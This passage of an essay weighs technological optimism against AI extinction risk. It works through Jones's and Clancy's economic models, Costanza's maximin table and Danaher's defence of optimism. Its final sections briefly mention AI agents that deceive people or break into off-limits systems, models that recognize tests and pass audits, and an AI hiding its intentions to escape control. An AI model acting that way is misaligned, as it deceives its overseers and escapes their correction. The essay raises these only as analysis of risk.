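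As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, v is then 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level.

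| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

All three rows assume the same yearly risk and the same growth. One person would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, and another would stop at one in fifty, only because they value extra wealth differently.

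In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble that happens when people adopt the AI. They should go ahead if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if people survive).

He calculated this limit for four possible sets of benefits. AI could raise growth from 2% to 10% a year or lead to a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once. Either could come with or without medical advances that halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

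| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Suppose two people both put the risk at 3%, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, and expect 10% growth without longer lives. The one whose γ is 2 should adopt the AI because the risk is below their cutoff of 4.9%, while the one whose γ is 3 should reject it because the risk is above their cutoff of 1.9%. They disagree even though neither has made a mistake about history. Economists can estimate γ from how people save and buy insurance, but those choices don't settle how much risk a society ought to take with its survival.

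Infinite wealth makes little difference when γ is 2 or more, because consumption can add only so much welfare. Longer lives make a large difference because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. Whether AI would double lifespans is a factual question, so the second and fourth columns also show how a disagreement about medicine could lead to opposite policies.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 if the singularity doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. Many people would take such results as a reason to reject the rule of adding up everyone's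 welfare rather than accept the gamble.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all the limits. The model leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, listed in his slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025).

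### How dangerous would science have to be?

The economist Matt Clancy (2023) made a similar calculation for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he used to think the value of faster science was obvious, but that "taking it as a given seems like a mistake". He studies the danger from engineered viruses and leaves out AI takeover, because companies drive AI progress, largely outside the universities and public laboratories whose work he wanted to assess.

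Clancy begins with a parent who can pause science for a year. The pause would delay by a year the time when small groups can make extremely deadly viruses. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year after that. A year of science then costs 2d, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. Its benefit is that the grandchild's life is better by a fraction x because of higher income and y because of better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

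d = (x + y) / 2.

Clancy estimates x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, so the break-even danger is about 0.2% a year. His two fuller models put it at 0.15% and 0.13%. A danger of 0.15% a year is equivalent to a plague that kills 1% of humanity every six and a half years. From forecasts in the 2022 tournament, he derives a danger of about 0.002% a year using the superforecasters' answers and 0.04% using the biosecurity experts'. Both are well below the break-even level, so on either forecast the benefits of science outweigh even a very large number of deaths.

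That changes when Clancy includes extinction, which would also destroy the future's value. He measures that value in years of the present world's welfare and calculates how high it would have to be for pausing science to be the better choice.

| Forecast | Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare |
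| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years of present welfare |

The choice between the two rows is a judgment about probability. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and the experts' figure comes from only 14 people. But even people who agree on the experts' figure could reach opposite conclusions if they discount the future at different rates. Assuming a steady population and 1% growth, Clancy's method values the future at about 62 years of present welfare with a 2% discount rate, and about 150 years with a 1% rate. With the lower threshold of 95 years, someone who uses the 2% rate would continue with science, while someone who uses the 1% rate would pause it.

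Clancy and Jones also place different values on life. Clancy follows Open Philanthropy, the foundation he worked for, in valuing a year of healthy life at 2 on a scale where Jones's figure is about 6. This difference reverses one of Jones's results. With γ at 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, Jones's figure implies that people should never start using the AI, while Clancy's implies that they should use it for 30 years and accept a 45% total risk of extinction. Both figures are within the range economists use, and neither comes from the history of technology.

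### Costanza's payoff table

In Jones's and Clancy's models, people weigh each outcome by its probability, which some think is the wrong way to decide when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody knows the odds. In *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis* (2000), the ecological economist Robert Costanza set out the choice as a table. Society can follow the policies of technological optimists or of sceptics, and either group can turn out to be right about the world. He wrote a short history of the 21st century for each of the four combinations and asked 418 people to rate, from −10 to +10, how much they would like to live in each of these futures.

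| | Optimists are right about the world | Sceptics are right about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policies | "Star Trek": fusion power and space colonies (+2.5) | "Mad Max": oil runs out and society collapses (−8.1) |
| Sceptical policies | "Big Government": strict rules slow down growth (+1.0) | "Ecotopia": low consumption and close communities (+5.8) |

Costanza recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −8.1 for optimistic policies and +1.0 for sceptical ones, so he chooses the sceptical policies. He argues that society can play this game only once, doesn't know the probabilities, and should avoid large risks. He adds that people living under Big Government could switch to optimistic policies if fusion power arrived, but people living in Mad Max could not switch to Ecotopia.

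Someone who is willing to use probabilities can work out when the optimistic policies are better on average. If p is the chance that the optimists are right, that is when

2.5p − 8.1(1 − p) > 1.0p + 5.8(1 − p),

which is true if p is above about 90%. Suppose two people both put p at 95% and accept all four ratings. One compares averages, gets 1.97 for the optimistic policies and 1.24 for the sceptical ones, and chooses the optimistic ones. The other uses maximin and chooses the sceptical ones. They differ only in how they think people should act under risk.

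The ratings are also value judgments, and they varied widely. Scores for Star Trek ranged from −10 to +10, and men liked it more than women did. Swedes rated Big Government +2.3 on average, almost as high as they rated Star Trek. Someone who preferred Big Government to Star Trek and Ecotopia to Mad Max would choose sceptical policies at every value of p.

Costanza calls his survey nonscientific. Most of the participants were in the audience for a speech at an Iowa college, and the rest were at lectures on natural resources or in a class on ecological economics. The way he wrote the scenarios may matter more than whom he surveyed. In Ecotopia people work 20 hours a week or less and have time for music, and the table includes no case in which sceptical policies lead to disaster. If excessive caution delayed a vaccine against a deadly plague, the worst outcome of sceptical policies could be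 as bad as Mad Max, and maximin would no longer favour them. Maximin is also hard to follow consistently, since the worst outcome of almost any journey is death. It is more persuasive for a few irreversible choices, but the result then depends heavily on which disasters someone puts in the table.

### When a policy passes for a forecast

In public debate, someone who would adopt Jones's AI at a 3% risk is likely to be called an "optimist", and someone who would refuse it a "doomer". Listeners may then assume that the two disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and start arguing about the history of trains, coffee and the ozone layer. That history can't settle whether a 3% risk is too high.

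Optimists hide a value judgment when they say that AI will probably turn out well and that governments should therefore leave it alone. "Probably" could mean 97%, and whether the remaining 3% is acceptable depends on risk aversion (γ), the discount rate and the value of a life. Pessimists do the same when they say that there is a 10% chance of doom and that developers must therefore stop. With a 10% risk and a γ of 3, Jones's model favours going ahead if AI would double lifespans and stopping if it would not. It is useful to ask either side what probability would change their mind about the policy, because anyone who answers "none" is not relying on a forecast.

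Holding certain values does not justify relying on bad evidence, such as a list of foolish fears or a story about displaced species. Separating forecasts from value judgments makes such evidence easier to spot, because people can no longer defend a weak forecast by pointing to how much is at stake.

It also raises the question of who should decide. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so may reasonably accept more risk. In his simplest model with γ at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. If the risk were 1.2%, the first two would want to go ahead and the third would not, but all three would face the same danger.

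## Can optimism be justified as a commitment?

Danaher thinks nobody can defend a confident forecast that technology will make the future good. He still thinks people can reasonably be optimists, because optimism is more than a forecast. A couple who marry despite knowing the divorce rate are predicting that they will stay together, but they are also promising to do things that make it more likely. If technological optimism resembles such a promise, it could be reasonable even though history can't show that AI will turn out well.

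### What a stance involves

Danaher adapts his account of optimism from Prescott's account of pessimism. In *What Pessimism Is*, Prescott (2012) argues that pessimists must not only believe the bad prevails over the good but also be personally invested, caring enough about the outcome to feel a loss if it goes badly. His example is the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who reasoned his way to gloomy conclusions in his study but could no longer take them to heart after dining and playing backgammon with friends. On Prescott's account, Hume was a pessimist only while his gloomy conclusions mattered to him.

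Two people can therefore agree that AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and still take different stances. One takes a job testing AI models to help prevent it, while the other accepts the figure and carries on as before.

A stance also includes a commitment to maintain it. Such a commitment can help a marriage survive quarrels, but it is a fault in a forecast, which should change whenever the evidence does. Prescott's dissertation, *On Pessimism* (2012), separates whether the evidence supports a stance from whether it is prudent to hold it. For example, it may be prudent for a patient with a 20% chance of recovery to be hopeful, but the patient should still put the chance at 20%.

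### Is technological optimism a superstition?

The most serious objection Danaher considers is that optimism about future technology is irrational because it depends on facts nobody can know yet. Keary (2016), in *The new prometheans*, makes this objection to the models behind mainstream climate policy. Danaher explains that modellers often assume technology will improve smoothly, whereas in the past it has improved in bursts, with long idle periods and a good deal of luck. Keary calls policies that rely on these models "a major gamble".

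However, *The Implications of Technical Change for Climate Policy and Decarbonization Scenarios* (Henze, 2023) reviews evidence that climate scenarios have consistently underestimated low-carbon energy. One reason is that modellers chose cautious learning rates. A learning rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its total production doubles. After ten doublings, a rate of 20% cuts the cost to 11% of its starting level, while a rate of 10% cuts it only to 35%. Some modellers also set a minimum cost without good grounds. In reality, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 89% between 2009 and 2019.

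Other technologies have fallen short of forecasts, as carbon capture did of those made in the 2022 tournament. Keary seems right that technical progress is hard to predict. But the errors go in both directions, so they don't show that forecasters are usually too optimistic.

Wilson (2017), in *Techno-Optimism and Rational Superstition*, makes the stronger charge that optimists tacitly rely on something like help from the future. When nobody knows the odds, he argues, an optimistic attitude could improve the outcome only if it were somehow rewarded from the future. He illustrates this with a scene from the film *Interstellar* in which an astronaut tries to dock with a wildly spinning spacecraft. The astronaut's robot tells him that this is impossible, and he replies that it is necessary. He succeeds, and it later turns out that humans of the future have been helping their ancestors.

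But expectations can affect the future through ordinary causes. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Wilson discusses self-fulfilling predictions in economics, but he seems mistaken in treating them as a kind of backward causation.

Wilson's argument also applies to far more than technology. Following Hume, he says nobody can prove that the past is a guide to the future, so all reasoning from experience involves a leap of faith. If that is superstition, so is expecting bread to be nourishing, and optimists about technology are no more superstitious than anyone else. Wilson grants that people have practical reasons to trust prediction, and suggests that this favours optimism because a pessimist would have to predict that prediction will fail. But pessimists can trust prediction too, as when they predict that a bomb will explode.

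Wilson is more persuasive when he cites the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is very expensive. Optimists who plan to correct AI's faults as they appear need a way around this dilemma, such as tests that reveal the faults early.

One of Danaher's replies is that if the good prevails today, people need only keep things roughly as they are, which requires no faith in unknown inventions. This reply works badly for AI, because building AI is a large departure from the present, so someone who only wanted to preserve the present might prefer not to build it.

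He also replies that the charge of irrationality applies equally to pessimism. If nobody has reliable probabilities, a confident prediction of doom is no better founded than a confident prediction of success. Wilson himself says that neither attitude is warranted without known odds. This is a fair answer to a pessimist, but it supports neutrality rather than optimism. There is also still a case for precautions, since people buy fire insurance without knowing how likely a fire is.

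### Danaher's agency-based defence

Danaher's main defence is an optimism about what people can do together. It has four steps:

1. It is at least possible, and perhaps probable, that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail.
2. Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on people's collective choices, including the goals they set and the institutions they build.
3. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act in ways that bring success.
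4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

The first step is easy to accept because even a 1% chance of success or of disaster counts as a possibility. The second step has good historical support, since sewers, factory laws and the treaty on CFCs all required people to organize. It would be false for AI only if the outcome were already settled, for example because no one could control a very capable system or because such systems would be safe whatever anyone did. Some people may doubt the second step for political reasons. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* suggests that the real source of anxiety about technology may be doubt that societies can debate it and find good answers.

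The third step is a claim about psychology, which Danaher adapts from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. Her *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018) draws on studies of couples by Sandra Murray and colleagues, who found that people who rated their partners more highly than the partners rated themselves tended to have happier and more stable relationships. Over time the high ratings also became more accurate, apparently because the partners tried to live up to them. Shelley Taylor and colleagues found that men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they didn't have the virus. This optimism went together with healthier habits and less avoidance of the problem.

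Optimism doesn't always help. Bortolotti also describes students who overrated their academic ability. They felt better than their classmates at first, but their results were no better, and over time they lost interest in their studies. When they missed the grades they expected, they began to think grades mattered less. Bortolotti concludes that optimistic beliefs lead to success when they keep people working towards a goal after setbacks, and can lead to failure when they make people feel invulnerable.

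That conclusion limits Danaher's fourth step, because people should cultivate the belief only if it leads them to work rather than feel safe. The evidence is also largely correlational, so some people may have been hopeful because their relationships or health were already good. And the benefit was sometimes purely psychological. Some women with breast cancer insisted they had been cured when their medical records showed that the disease was progressing, and this belief was associated with good mental health.

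### From patients to whole societies

Danaher extends this evidence from individuals to humanity as a whole but cites no studies of societies. Some of the psychology may carry over. A company that knows the public trusts it may try to deserve that trust, much as Murray's partners did. But expecting an AI model to be safe will not fix a flaw in it.

Persistence also helps most when people can fail and try again. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (Rioux, 2022) discusses hope as a source of perseverance in long, difficult tasks, such as learning an instrument or getting a PhD. A student who fails an exam can retake it. Developers can likewise try again after a recoverable harm, but not after a permanent loss of control over AI.

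Overconfidence is more dangerous in a society than in a patient, who mostly risks their own health. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to release a powerful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, the good judgment of the other companies would not prevent it.

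Optimism may also make a society less vigilant. On The Brains Blog, Bortolotti recalled that at the end of January 2020 leading epidemiologists predicted that the new coronavirus could infect 40–70% of the world's population. In February, people in many European countries put their own risk at around 1%, which gave them little reason to prepare. Wishful thinking may not explain the whole gap, since some of them may have reasonably expected governments to contain the virus, as they had contained SARS in 2003.

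Climate policy is a longer example. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace how international climate goals changed from the 1980s onwards alongside a series of promised technologies, from nuclear power to carbon removal. They argue that each promise made it easier for governments to put off cutting emissions. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet* describes forty years of such delay, which it says was not necessarily intentional. It is hard to know how much the promises mattered, because governments had other reasons for delay, including cost and the hope that other countries would act first. But the history shows how confidence that people can solve a problem may turn into an expectation that someone will do so later.

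The history of solar power is more favourable to Danaher. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when it was still very expensive, partly in the hope that a larger market would make it cheap. Manufacturers expanded, especially in China, and costs fell. People who believed that solar power could become cheap helped make it cheap. Wagner (2023) similarly argues that anyone who expects new technology to solve climate change should want governments to speed up its use.

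*American Techno-Optimism*, an essay in a collection on American exceptionalism, argues that treating technological progress as destiny encourages people to accept the status quo. Danaher could agree, since he rejects the idea that things will get better without human effort. But in practice people may confuse the belief that we can solve a problem with the belief that it will be solved, and only the first gives them a reason to start work.

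### Effort and probability

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers skip a certain kind of safety work and a 6% chance if they do it. At present there is a 40% chance that they will do it, so the overall risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 6% = 8.4%.

If believing in success makes developers more determined and raises the chance that they do the work to 70%, the risk falls to 7.2%. If the same belief makes them complacent and lowers that chance to 20%, the risk rises to 9.2%. Danaher is right that a belief can change the outcome, but the belief can do so only by changing what people do. Once somebody knows whether the developers did the work, learning how hopeful they were adds nothing. In symbols,

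P(catastrophe | work, hope) = P(catastrophe | work) = 6%.

People's hope justifies a lower estimate of AI risk only if there is evidence that it is leading them to work on reducing that risk.

The reason to do the work is that it would lower the risk from 10% to 6%. Someone who is worried but thinks precautions help has a good reason to act, while someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% whatever anyone does has little. This fits van der Lugt's claim in *In defence of pessimism* that pessimism can motivate people more than optimism. Rioux suggests that hope can also keep people motivated, partly through what they pay attention to. Developers could keep the possibility of success in mind without thinking it more likely than the evidence supports.

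Lowering a risk estimate to keep people's spirits up can do damage. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% risk, and a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%. A manager who lowers the estimate to 0.3% will reject a precaution that the company should take.

### Does an estimate follow the evidence?

A person can hold optimism as a commitment and still revise their estimates of the risk honestly. One way to check is to ask them, before any result is known, what finding would raise their estimates and by how much. The sceptics in the 2023 study passed this test when they said how much a warning from METR would raise theirs.

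The answers must also be consistent. If one result would raise an estimate, the opposite result must lower it, because today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 1%, thinks there is a 20% chance that an audit will catch a model deceiving its developers, and says this would raise their estimate to 4%. A clean audit must then lower it to 0.25%, since 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

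Optimists fail this test if they count either audit result as evidence of lower risk, saying that a clean audit shows the model is safe and that catching a deceptive model shows the safety system works. Pessimists fail it if they treat bad behaviour as proof that a model is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. If models can recognize tests, a clean audit may be weak evidence of safety, but clean and failed audits can't both be evidence of danger.

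Another check is whether people apply the same reasoning to technologies and institutions they dislike. Someone who trusts companies to learn from their mistakes with AI, but thinks regulators never learn from theirs, should explain the difference. So should someone who thinks a few companies could never agree on safety rules but nearly 200 governments could agree on a ban.

Changing the reference class also tests an estimate. Some change in the estimate is reasonable, since different comparisons carry different information. But if it drops sharply under a comparison the person can't rule out, it was too confident.

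### Testing Pinker and Yampolskiy

Pinker offers an optimistic argument to test. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his view that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems". A suitable pessimistic text is Yampolskiy's interview with Fridman, in which Yampolskiy put the chance of existential catastrophe above 99.99%.

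Pinker's argument seems to imply that machines which never went through natural selection will not seek power. AI agents that deceive people or break into off-limits systems are some evidence against this, though so far they have mostly done these things to finish a task, not to dominate anyone. However, "not an inevitable feature" is a much weaker claim. It would still be true if nine out of ten advanced systems sought power, so hardly any finding could count against it. Only the stronger claim can reassure people, and evidence can test it.

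If AI lacks human cruelty because it did not evolve as humans did, it may lack human sympathy for the same reason. Developers can train a model to behave kindly, but its safety then depends on how well the training works. Pinker also sets AI apart from violent primates such as humans, but today's language models learn from text that humans wrote. Their different origin is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, though this doesn't show that they inherit human ambitions.

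Evidence could test Yampolskiy's assumption that safety would require complex software with no bugs for a hundred years. Proof that people can reliably contain a flawed but highly capable system should lower his estimate of the risk. But he already grants that the next few generations of AI may be safe, so their good behaviour would change it little. He also starts at 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1, so even a discovery 100 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't would leave the risk at 99%. Someone who starts at 0.01% is equally hard to move in the other direction.

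Yampolskiy's point that an attacker needs only one gap also applies to an AI that is trying to escape control. The AI is software too, and it may have to hide its intentions from many observers for a long time, when one slip could expose it. A more intelligent system would presumably make fewer mistakes, but Yampolskiy would need to show why its defences against discovery could be nearly perfect when human defences can't be.

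His estimate also depends heavily on the reference class. If he gave 90% weight to his comparison with complex software and 10% to one in which the risk of catastrophe is 10%, his estimate of the risk would fall to about 91%. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 0.01% to 9%, a 900-fold increase. To keep his estimate above 99.99%, he would have to give the milder comparison almost no weight.
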